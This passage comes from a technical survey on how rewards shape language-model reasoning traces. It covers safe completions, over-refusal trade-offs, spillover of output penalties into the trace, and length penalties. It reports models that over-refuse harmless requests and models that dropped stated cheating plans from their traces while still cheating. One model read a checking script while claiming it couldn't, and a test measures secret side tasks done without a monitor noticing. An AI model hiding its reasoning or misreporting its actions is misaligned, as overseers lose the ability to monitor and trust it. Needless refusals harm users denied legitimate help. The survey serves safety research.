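Both scores run from 0 to 1, and both reward models receive only the request and the final answer, not the trace. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative. As an illustration, suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a bare apology scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The rewards are then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. For example, if a user asks about the methods of car thieves, the model may describe well-known methods in general terms.

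A third option, answering in part, also changes the threshold calculation. With C = 9H again, suppose a partial answer carries 5% of the harm of a full one and 40% of the loss from wrongly refusing. At a 10% probability of harm, complying fully and refusing both have an expected loss of 0.9H, while the partial answer's is about 0.41H. The partial answer has the lowest expected loss at any probability between about 4.5% and 57%, so the model no longer needs a precise estimate of the user's intentions.

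OpenAI tested the idea by comparing two models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The models were identical except that one was trained with refusals and the other with safe completions. Safe completions improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious requests, apart from a slight fall on malicious requests about illegal activity. On a sample of 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%.

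Most of the increase in helpfulness came from malicious requests, where helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score, so a model that adds advice to its refusals will score higher even if it refuses just as often. The gain was small on benign requests, where over-refusal occurs. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, still declined to give figures for the fireworks question, although it offered a checklist and pointed to professional standards. A licensed operator would still have been refused, though more politely. *ALTSTEER* (2026) explicitly aims to make refusals more constructive without changing what the model refuses.

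### Whether the reasoning does any work

Training a model to reason about safety doesn't guarantee that the reasoning affects its decision. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. An automatic moderation tool scored each trace and answer for harmfulness. Most traces stayed in the least harmful of five bands. When a trace became harmful, the answer tended to be more harmful too, so the models rarely considered a dangerous interpretation and then recovered from it. Kim and Kumar conclude that reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made.

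Their test doesn't show that the model decided before it wrote the trace. The prompts were clearly harmful, so a trace that goes straight to refusal may be correct. The link between harmful traces and harmful answers would also appear if the trace guided the answer. To show that the decision came first, researchers would have to look inside the network or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

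On harmful prompts, Kim and Kumar reward the trace for exploring the dangerous interpretation, up to a limit, and the answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they reward helpfulness. At first, they added the trace and answer scores into a single reward for the whole text. Answers soon became as safe as they could be, but traces kept getting more harmful. The harmfulness spread to harmless tasks and made those answers less helpful. Kim and Kumar then stopped updating the model on responses whose answers were already fully safe, and the traces became milder than before, because safe traces and safe answers tend to occur together.

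Separate rewards avoid this problem because the trace tokens receive credit only for the trace score and the answer tokens only for the answer score, much as DCPO separated correctness from confidence. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. A single reward for both parts gave 0.910, and a reward for the answer alone gave 0.892. These differences are small, and the measure is lenient because it uses the quadratic mean, which ranks scores of 1.0 and 0.8 (0.906) above two scores of 0.9 (0.900). Each result also comes from one model, made by averaging four training runs, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would change if the experiment were repeated.

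SEAR's developers assume that a model benefits from exploring risky ideas at length. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, a paper at the ACL conference, found little benefit from length. They used SFT without any reward, training four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 answers to benign ones. The reasoning in the examples was either long, short, or a fixed template that goes through eight categories of harm, writes a verdict for each and draws a conclusion. A fourth set had no reasoning and gave the same apology every time. These are averages over the four models, calculated from the paper's results:

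| Reasoning in the training examples | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59% | 2% |
| Long, with a prompt designed to avoid risky patterns | 6% | 7.5% |
| Short | 7% | 7% |
| Template | 4% | 9% |
| None | 32% | 5% |

Going through a checklist protected the models about as well as long deliberation. The long traces mostly added speculation about the user, such as whether they were just curious, which rarely changed the verdict. Some reasoning usually helped, since the fixed apology left three of the four models much easier to attack. For the fourth, Qwen3-14B, the apology alone gave the lowest attack rate of all (1.3%) and few false refusals, but the model's score on a programming test dropped from 64% to 26%.

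The attacks started from 50 plainly harmful questions, which a short check can identify, but harder cases might need more thought. With only 150 harmless prompts per model, the differences in false refusals are too small and irregular to show that any length is better. Both these prompts and the 100 benign training examples came from XSTest, so refusal rates on other requests could be higher.

Those 100 examples affected over-refusal more than reasoning style did. Without them, a 7-billion-parameter model refused up to 55% of the harmless prompts. With them, it refused 7–12%, depending on the reasoning style, but attack success rose from 1–2% to 4–7%.

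*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. For harmful prompts, a grading model gives separate rewards for assessing safety in the trace, keeping harmful content out of both trace and answer, keeping the two consistent, and giving useful advice in the answer. SEAR's traces, by contrast, explore harmful ideas on purpose. For benign prompts, the grader rewards the model for recognizing in the trace that the request is harmless, answering consistently with that judgment, and being correct and helpful. On three over-refusal tests, the model wrongly refused an average of 4.7% of prompts before safety training, 47.7% after training without the rewards for benign prompts, and 22.3% after training with them.

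SEAR and SAVeR² push the reasoning trace in opposite directions, yet both report less over-refusal than rival methods, so neither direction seems essential. SEAR, SAVeR², Zhang's SFT and the trigger remedy all train on harmless requests and reward or demonstrate answering them. The trigger study suggests that this training helps most when the harmless requests look like the harmful ones.

### Whether some over-refusal is a fair price

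A developer could reply that false refusals are irritating but harmful answers are worse, so some irritation is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues call a 12% over-refusal rate an acceptable trade-off for the safety they gained. The threshold calculation supports the general point, because any cautious policy will sometimes refuse harmless requests. But whether a particular over-refusal rate is acceptable depends on how much safety the policy adds.

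The SAVeR² results allow a rough estimate of how much worse wrongly complying must be than wrongly refusing for the training to be worthwhile. Training with the benign rewards raised average safety on harmful prompts from 51.7% to 96.0%, but added 17.7 false refusals per 100 harmless prompts. If one in ten sensitive-looking requests is harmful, that exchange is worthwhile when wrongly complying is at least 3.6 times as bad as wrongly refusing, and few people would dispute that it is. Leaving out the benign rewards raised safety by another 2.9 points, to 99.0%, but added a further 25.3 false refusals per 100 harmless prompts. Wrongly complying would have to be about 78 times as bad to justify this. The estimate assumes that the test prompts represent real requests, but both the harmful and the harmless ones were deliberately difficult. Even so, the last few points of safety brought far more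 false refusals per point than the earlier gains.

A ratio of 78 is far too low for some subjects. If an answer could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer may reasonably refuse even if harm is very unlikely. OpenAI's team notes that refusing everything remotely related to dangerous biology would block a lot of legitimate education and research. On 620 prompts in this area, their safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

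In *SSP-Bench*, safer models tend to over-refuse more, but this correlation across models doesn't determine how much safety any one model would lose by refusing fewer harmless requests. In the trigger study, SFT with matched examples cut refusals of everyday requests by 36 points and of harmful requests by 7 points. Whether that trade-off is good depends on H, which developers seldom measure. *Say No Too Often*, a survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), notes that the same over-refusal rate can mean very different experiences for users, and that the boundary of safe help differs between healthcare, finance and law. Refusing to write a joke about an inbox does almost no harm, while a pharmacist who asks which dose of a drug is dangerous may need the answer at once.

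## How reward reaches the reasoning trace and changes its style

SEAR and SAVeR² score the reasoning trace, but rewarding only the final answer also changes it. Developers therefore can't prevent such changes just by hiding the trace from the grader.

### The gradient through trace and answer

Let x be the request, z the trace and y the answer. The model writes the trace with probability π(z|x) and then the answer with probability π(y|x,z), and the reward R(y) depends only on the answer. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise the average reward fastest:

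gradient = E[R(y) × (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x,z))]

E is the average over many traces and answers that the model writes. The term ∇log π(z|x) is the change in parameters that would make this trace more likely, and ∇log π(y|x,z) is the change that would make this answer more likely after this trace. There are two terms because the probability of the whole text is the product of two probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. R(y) multiplies both terms, so if the answer earns a reward, the update also reinforces the trace before it, although no grader looked at that trace.

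Because GRPO subtracts the average reward, a trace becomes more likely only if its answer did better than average. Over many samples, the effective reward of a trace is the average reward of the answers that follow it. On the train question, suppose half of the model's traces count forward to 17:00 and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half subtract digit by digit and succeed 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.75, so counting forward gets +0.15 on average and subtracting gets −0.15. Training therefore makes the model count forward more often, even though the reward program checks only for the answer "2 hours 35 minutes". *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats the trace as an intermediate representation, which training shapes to help produce a high-reward output.

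If a phrase in the trace doesn't affect the answer, the training updates that make it more likely and less likely cancel on average. They don't cancel exactly in any one batch, so a phrase can become more common because it happened to appear in successful traces. A correctness reward also does nothing to preserve qualities that readers value, such as keeping to one language.

The wording of R1-Zero's reasoning changed considerably when DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model with a reward for correct answers and layout. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that ten words associated with reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, so some of the later increase may reflect longer traces.

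### Styles copied from examples

Supervised fine-tuning changes the trace most directly, since the model learns to copy the example traces. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of examples written in a conversational thinking style. The traces in two of its published fine-tuning examples, one about a Python class and one about a poem, both begin with "Okay, I need to".

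Models can also pick up unintended features of the examples. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese. They had no large collection of native Cantonese traces, so they machine-translated some from other languages. The table shows results for both models through training. Trace lengths are averages over only eight test prompts, and scores come from HKCanto-Eval, a multiple-choice benchmark covering general knowledge, Cantonese and Hong Kong.

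| Stage | 8B model: trace tokens | 8B model: score | 30B model: trace tokens | 30B model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on traces | 468 | 69.5 | 1,442 | 74.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26 | 49.0 | 158 | 61.9 |
| DPO | 332 | 59.2 | 322 | 64.2 |
| RLVR | 232 | Not fully recovered | 155 | 73.2 |

Cheng and colleagues removed the reasoning from a quarter of the smaller model's fine-tuning examples so that it could still answer without reasoning. On a larger set of about 61,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model left the trace empty in 64.5% of its replies. They explain that an empty pair of tags is very easy to predict, so the model learned to produce it. Sometimes the model still reasoned, but it did the calculation in the answer after closing an empty trace.

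The larger model instead sometimes got stuck in repetition loops. The Cantonese examples had short traces, and the model's own traces shrank to about a tenth of their earlier length on the eight prompts. On the benchmark, though, a quarter of its responses ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens. In these responses, it reached the correct answer early and then kept repeating self-checking phrases meaning "but wait" and "maybe the problem is that".

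### Preference pairs with different traces

DPO changes the reasoning trace whenever the two replies in a pair have different traces. A reply's log-probability includes the log-probability of its trace, so raising the preferred reply relative to the rejected one also favors the preferred reply's trace, even if the judge compared only the answers.

Cheng and colleagues used this to fix the empty traces. They sampled four replies per prompt from the fine-tuned models, had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash grade them, and ranked them by a combination of grade, trace language, and the lengths of the trace and answer. They never preferred a reply whose trace was in a language other than Cantonese. After training on about 12,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the smaller model wrote a trace for all eight test prompts and regained half of the benchmark score it had lost. The larger model gained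 only 2.3 points, mainly from fewer responses getting stuck in loops.

Training on the pairs also made the models less likely to follow the benchmark's instruction to reply with a single letter. The team had required the preferred reply to have the longer final answer, and no part of the ranking rewarded following instructions. The share of single-letter answers fell from 99% before fine-tuning to 70% after supervised fine-tuning and 10% after DPO. Some correct answers probably went uncounted as a result, so the scores in the last two rows of the table are too low by an unknown amount.

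### Rewards for language, layout and individual steps

A developer can also reward a style directly, as DeepSeek did when it added the share of trace words in the target language to R1's reward. *DeepSeek-R1* compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without this language reward. The traces stayed consistent in language with the reward but mixed languages more and more as training went on without it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made performance in coding slightly worse. One small model is weak evidence of how much a language reward reduces performance, but the steady drift without it confirms that rewarding correctness alone did not keep the language consistent.

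Because this reward is added to the reward for a correct answer, a model can earn it without solving the problem. If a correct answer earns 1, then a correct answer after a trace with 60% of its words in the target language earns 1.6, and a wrong answer after a perfectly consistent trace earns 1. GRPO can also magnify small differences in style, which supply the entire training signal on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. For example, if all eight responses to a question are correct, and four have a language score of 0.95 and four a score of 1, the standard deviation is 0.025. Dividing by it gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four responses were wrong, four were right and their language scores were equal.

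Cheng and colleagues multiply by the language score instead:

reward = language and script score × layout check × (0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × form)

The layout check is 1 if the response starts with exactly one non-empty trace and 0 otherwise. It also rejects traces filled with placeholders such as "none" or "no reasoning". A response whose main script is Latin when the user expects Cantonese scores zero, even if the answer is good. The "form" score covers markers of reasoning steps and the lengths of the trace and the answer. It makes up half of the sum in brackets, so a wrong answer with perfect form and language still earns 0.5.

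With this reward, the larger model came within 1.2 points of its original benchmark score while reasoning in Cantonese, which the original version did not do reliably. The smaller model recovered less. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the language and correctness rewards, since both were introduced at this stage.

With process rewards, training reinforces each step according to its own score and the scores of the steps after it. This can help the model learn which step went wrong, but it also means training can optimise the wording of each step. If every correct step earned a point, the model could gain by splitting "From 14:50 to 17:00 is 2 hours 10 minutes" into one step to 15:00 and another to 17:00. Averaging the points would remove that incentive, but a safe, obvious step would still score better than a risky one that might solve a hard problem. If the grader is a learned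 model that gives higher scores to lists or a confident tone, it will do so for the reasoning too. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, including those for process rewards, citing reward hacking, the computing needed to retrain them and the added complexity.

Graders can also penalise steps for their content, such as a stated plan to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this can remove the stated plan from the trace while the model continues to cheat.

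### Spillover from the answer to the trace

OpenAI's proposed solution was to apply such penalties only to the output, using monitors with no access to the trace. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026), Drori and colleagues found that a penalty on the answer can still suppress the same content in the trace, an effect called spillover, and identified two mechanisms behind it.

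A penalty applied only to the answer can still change the trace in two ways. First, the effect can generalise. The same parameters produce the trace and the answer, so an update that makes the model avoid a topic in its answers can make it avoid the topic everywhere. The second way follows from the gradient above. Suppose all the answers are correct, and each earns 1 point, or 0 if it mentions a hint that gave the solution away. Half the answers mention the hint when the trace does, but only a tenth mention it when the trace doesn't. The average rewards are then 0.5 and 0.9, so training favours traces that leave the hint out, although the penalty never applied to the trace.

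Each mechanism has its own remedy. To stop generalisation, Drori and colleagues use separate models for the trace and the answer, a design called "mind and face". To stop the reinforcement of traces that make approved answers likelier, they use reward targeting, which removes the penalty from the trace's part of the gradient:

gradient = E[task reward × ∇log π(z|x) + (task reward − penalty) × ∇log π(y|x,z)]

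In the example, both kinds of trace would then have an effective reward of 1, and training would favour neither. SEAR's separate rewards work in a similar way, but a single network produces both the trace and the answer, so what it learns for one could still generalise to the other.

The team tried the remedies in three settings, with ten training runs for each condition.

| Setting | What the penalty on the answer targeted | Effect on the trace | Both remedies together |
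|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in a computer terminal | Mentions of the script that checks the solution | Fewer mentions of reading the solution from the script | No spillover, and a high training reward |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | The derivative written out in full | The written-out derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same training reward |
| Questions with a hint | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint | About as many mentions as without a penalty, but a training reward near zero |

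In the terminal setting, the team randomised the correct answers, so the only reliable way to succeed was to read the solution stored in the script. The penalised model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, so it was still reading the script even though its trace mentioned this less often. This happened both when the penalty was triggered by a single word and when a language model judged whether the answer discussed reading the script. In the hint setting, the correct answers were also random, and only the hint revealed them.

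The polynomial result is a different kind of effect. The derivative of (x − 1)²(x − 2), for instance, expands to 3x² − 8x + 5, but the product rule leads to the factored form (x − 1)(3x − 5) without that expansion. If the expanded derivative is missing from the trace, the model may have solved the problem another way. Drori and colleagues accept that this is changing the reasoning, not hiding it. The change still matters to a developer who expected a rule about answers to leave the reasoning unchanged.

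The remedies worked well in two settings and badly in the third. With hints, each remedy on its own kept the mentions in the trace but lowered the training reward. That result doesn't fit the abstract's description of the remedies as a Pareto improvement, which would make the trace more informative without any loss of performance.

An earlier version of the experiments gives an example of spillover. When the team penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the answer, the phrase nearly vanished from the traces, but the model kept reading the solution from a variable with that name. When a language model judged the answers instead, the trained model often read the checking script and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't. The judge's penalty also lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. One run with four times as much training recovered part of that loss, so longer training may reduce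 it.

The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and the model had little need to write down the information it omitted. Copying a stored solution doesn't require a long calculation. Drori and colleagues note that their results don't contradict earlier findings that traces stay informative when the model needs them to complete the task. Spillover is therefore more likely to remove evidence of simple misbehaviour than evidence of a plan that requires many written steps.

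### What developers let their graders see

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company does not train against monitors of the reasoning trace or of the model's internal activations, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the traces screened some of the supervised fine-tuning data, and a technical error gave reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating graphical computer interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error occurred in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

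Access to the reasoning trace affects the reward only if the reward code uses the trace. A program that extracts a number from the answer would give the same reward with or without the trace, but a preference model given the whole text would score the reasoning along with the answer. Anthropic confirms that preference models were involved in some cases, but says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

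SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, gives some reason for concern. In transcripts with long traces, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the error.

Anthropic's later report of August 2026, quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the share at 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three Opus models. These figures count episodes actually used in training, which may explain part of the gap between 5.1% and 8%. The company also admits that it found more leaks after thinking almost all of them were fixed. In thezvi's summary, Anthropic now believes that the leaks substantially damaged its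 ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its traces, although it found no sign that the traces had become less faithful.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that simple checks could have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. An earlier leak in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same sample would have less than a 1% chance of catching it. To detect such rare leaks, Redwood Research suggests changing only the trace in many recorded episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

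Fixing the code would not remove every influence on the traces. Early in training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had imitated still earlier ones. Anthropic says this line goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so a habit of leaving things out could have been passed down by imitation. A Redwood Research staff member guesses that the accidental leaks are not the main source of pressure on Claude's traces, partly because the model doesn't strongly distinguish its thinking from its output. That would be spillover by generalisation, which keeping graders away from the trace would not prevent.

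A developer can train the trace to be informative, not only shield it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds an objective that increases how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. On three benchmarks, this helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour from the trace.

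## Why reasoning traces grow, and what rewards for brevity do

A trace that helps a monitor also takes time and money to write, and rewarding correct answers can make traces much longer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote responses to mathematics problems that were about eight times as long as those of its base model. Its reward came from programs that checked its responses, so human raters' preference for long answers can't explain the growth. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the growth may be an unintended effect of the training algorithm.

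### Length as computation

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, about two arithmetic operations per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore does about 14 billion operations for one token and 14 trillion for a thousand. Each token it writes also becomes part of its input, so later steps can use intermediate results. To multiply 37 by 48 without any working, the model has to produce 1,776 directly. If it first writes that 37 × 40 is 1,480 and 37 × 8 is 296, it only has to add the two.

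Extra words in a trace can change what the model is able to work out, unlike those in a final answer, which mainly affect the reader. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares the tokens in a trace to the computing budget of a search program. The model can use a trace to try an approach, judge it and go back, and a longer trace has room for more attempts.

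How much a longer trace helps depends on the task. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to write traces of a requested length. Its accuracy in mathematics rose with the logarithm of trace length, so each doubling of length added about the same number of percentage points. The relation was weaker on MMLU, where many questions depend on knowing a fact.

### Why a correctness reward lengthens traces

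Training reinforces whatever kind of trace succeeds more often, so it can favour long traces even when length itself isn't rewarded. If attempts of 1,000 tokens solve a problem 60% of the time and attempts of 300 tokens only 40%, the long ones become more common. Once extra length stops helping, the reward doesn't make traces shorter, because a correct answer receives the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 1,000.

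The accident Liu and colleagues describe is in GRPO, which weights each response by its advantage over the others in its group. When rewards are right-or-wrong and k of G responses are right, the standard deviation in the advantage formula is √(k(G − k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses this expression to compare several algorithms. If four of eight responses are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

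GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, then averages over the response:

weight on each token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the response

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong response only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. Among right responses, it reinforces each token of the short one ten times as strongly as each token of the long one. GRPO therefore favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

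These two tendencies would cancel if length were unrelated to success and the model could not predict whether an attempt would succeed. But a trace often goes wrong long before it ends. Suppose an early mistake leaves a 10% chance of success in the group above. The expected advantage is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. Stopping at 100 tokens gives each token an average weight of −0.008, while continuing to 1,000 tokens gives −0.0008. Training therefore favours continuing, even if the chance of success stays at 10%. When a trace is going well, the expected advantage is positive and training favours stopping.

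Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each algorithm. In both runs, responses grew at first as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was about the same. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

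Other experiments support the mechanism. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model writes longer outputs when it trains on both right and wrong responses than when it trains only on right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) examines how right and wrong responses affect performance, and finds the same pattern under GRPO and the corrected version. The division seems to affect output length more than performance.

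Researchers have also seen traces grow under PPO, whose formula doesn't divide by length. Division by length could still explain this growth, because Liu and colleagues found it in all five popular open-source PPO programs they checked. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same fixed length and dividing by it does no harm.

The division probably can't explain R1-Zero's growth on its own. On 500 mathematics problems, correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while wrong ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the division should have favored shorter correct responses. A habit of writing more may have spread from wrong traces to correct ones. R1-Zero also solved harder problems, which need longer solutions, so we can't tell from these averages how much each cause contributed.

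### Overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues without improving the answer. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that are easy for people but designed to trigger needless reasoning in models. Some are unanswerable questions, and others test whether a model can ignore redundant material. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary. They often failed on prompts where GPT-4o, which writes no separate trace, was briefer and more accurate. The factor of 70 is a maximum on prompts designed to provoke overthinking, so models should waste far fewer tokens on ordinary requests.

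Models that act in an environment, for example by running commands, also overthink. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 4,018 records of such work, in which models tended to keep reasoning when they could have tried something and looked at the result.

The reasoning models named in *DNR Bench* date from early 2025, so its results don't show how much current flagship models overthink. *CAT* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on a slightly newer small model, Qwen3-8B, which used 5,549 tokens per response on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. That was 52% more than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an older model trained to imitate R1's traces. Qwen3-8B was also more accurate (96.2% against 91.7%), so the extra length was not obviously wasted. But further training shortened its responses by 36% without lowering accuracy, which suggests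 that much of that text was unnecessary.

Benchmarks of ordinary tasks would compare models more fairly than trick prompts do. *OckBench* (2025) measures accuracy and token use together in mathematics, programming and science. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) combines the two into a single score on 14 types of simple mathematics task.

### Penalties for length

As with answers, the simplest remedy is a fixed penalty per token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0003. A correct answer after 200 tokens earns 0.94, but one after 4,000 tokens earns −0.2, which is less than an immediate wrong guess would earn. The penalty has little effect on easy problems and teaches the model to give up on hard ones. Li, Ma and colleagues argue in *LEASH* that fixed penalties are hard to tune and don't adapt as the model improves. Their method adjusts the penalty during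 training to keep length near a limit.

Kimi k1.5's penalty compares lengths only among responses to the same question:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

Each attempt at a problem gets a length score, λ, which falls linearly from 0.5 for the shortest attempt to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives λ, and a wrong one receives λ or zero, whichever is lower. If three attempts are 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens long, their λ values are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The 200-token response gains 0.5 if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong, while the 1,000-token response loses 0.5 either way. Training adds this term, multiplied by a weight, to the correctness reward. A correct 5,000-token solution can still earn the full bonus if every other attempt was longer, so long solutions to hard problems aren't necessarily penalized. The penalty slowed learning early in training, so the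 Kimi team first trained without it and switched it on later.

*ThinkPrune* uses a cutoff instead. A response that hasn't finished by the token limit gets no reward, and the limit tightens over several rounds of training. On AIME 2024, this halved the length of the traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and lowered the model's performance by 2%.

### Target lengths

Aggarwal and Welleck let the user choose the length. During training, they added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each problem, with targets from 100 to 4,000, and used the reward

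reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target − length|

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, whether the trace is too long or too short. The resulting model, L1-Exact, has a reason to fill out a trace even after it has solved the problem. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit:

reward = correctness × (0.5 + 0.0003 × (limit − length))

The program keeps the factor in brackets between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens over.

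Average lengths were within about 3% of the target in mathematics, but missed it by 20–40% on other kinds of task. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models were 20 to 25 points more accurate than S1, a method that forces the length by cutting a trace off or inserting the word "Wait" to prolong it. A model can evidently learn to reason usefully within a small token budget, and cutting off a long trace badly underestimates how well it could perform within that budget.

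The training helped even at lengths typical of a model without long traces. Across four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Max averaged 46.2% accuracy with 720 tokens, while an ordinary Qwen model of about the same size averaged 41.0% with 752 tokens. L1-Exact averaged 41.2% with 758 tokens, so only L1-Max, which could stop early, was clearly more accurate than the ordinary model at this length.

With larger budgets, L1-Exact scored about one point below the same model trained without a length target. Most of that gap came from AIME, where an unrestricted model can write very long traces for the hardest problems. According to *E1*, the underlying difficulty is that a user who sets a number of tokens has to know beforehand how hard the problem is. *E1* instead lets the user request a relative level of effort, so that at full effort the length still adapts to the problem.

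### Preferring short, confident traces

Confidence-adaptive thinking (CAT) trains a model on pairs of responses, without human preference labels. Jiang and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 mathematics questions. CAT trains the model towards the shorter of two correct responses and the longer of two wrong ones. It favours pairs in which the shorter response is also the more confident. When both responses are correct, such pairs teach the model to stop once it is confident and correct. When both are wrong, they discourage quick, confident mistakes. CAT measures confidence by self-certainty, which is how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on a few possible next tokens, averaged over the response.

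CAT scores a right response at +1/length and a wrong one at −1/length. Liu and colleagues removed these same weights from GRPO as a fault (see the table above), but CAT uses them deliberately. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also ties reward to length deliberately. Its reward for a right answer falls from 2 to 1 as length increases, and its penalty for a wrong one shrinks from 10 to 0. Whether such weights shorten or lengthen traces probably depends on how often the model is right. A model that is usually right provides mostly pairs that favour brevity, and Jiang and colleagues note that their weakest model supplied more of the pairs that favour length.

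The table compares CAT with ConCISE, a rival method that shortens traces more. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model and further training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none | 91.7%, 3,657 tokens | 53.3%, 12,831 tokens | 49.2%, 8,553 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ConCISE | 89.5%, 2,187 tokens | 48.9%, 8,854 tokens | 50.2%, 6,030 tokens |
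| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, CAT | 93.9%, 2,431 tokens | 58.9%, 9,880 tokens | 54.0%, 7,781 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 96.2%, 5,549 tokens | 74.4%, 14,437 tokens | 59.9%, 7,241 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, ConCISE | 94.1%, 2,880 tokens | 74.4%, 10,190 tokens | 58.6%, 3,939 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, CAT | 96.6%, 3,546 tokens | 76.7%, 11,774 tokens | 60.9%, 4,819 tokens |

CAT shortened the traces on every test and never lowered accuracy. Its gains on AIME amount to only a few more correct answers, because the test has 30 problems and the results average three runs. The older model gained 5.6 points, or five answers out of 90, and Qwen3-8B gained 2.3 points, or two answers. Accuracy and token counts don't show whether selecting for sharp probabilities makes the model more overconfident when it is wrong.

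### Traces that shrank without a length reward

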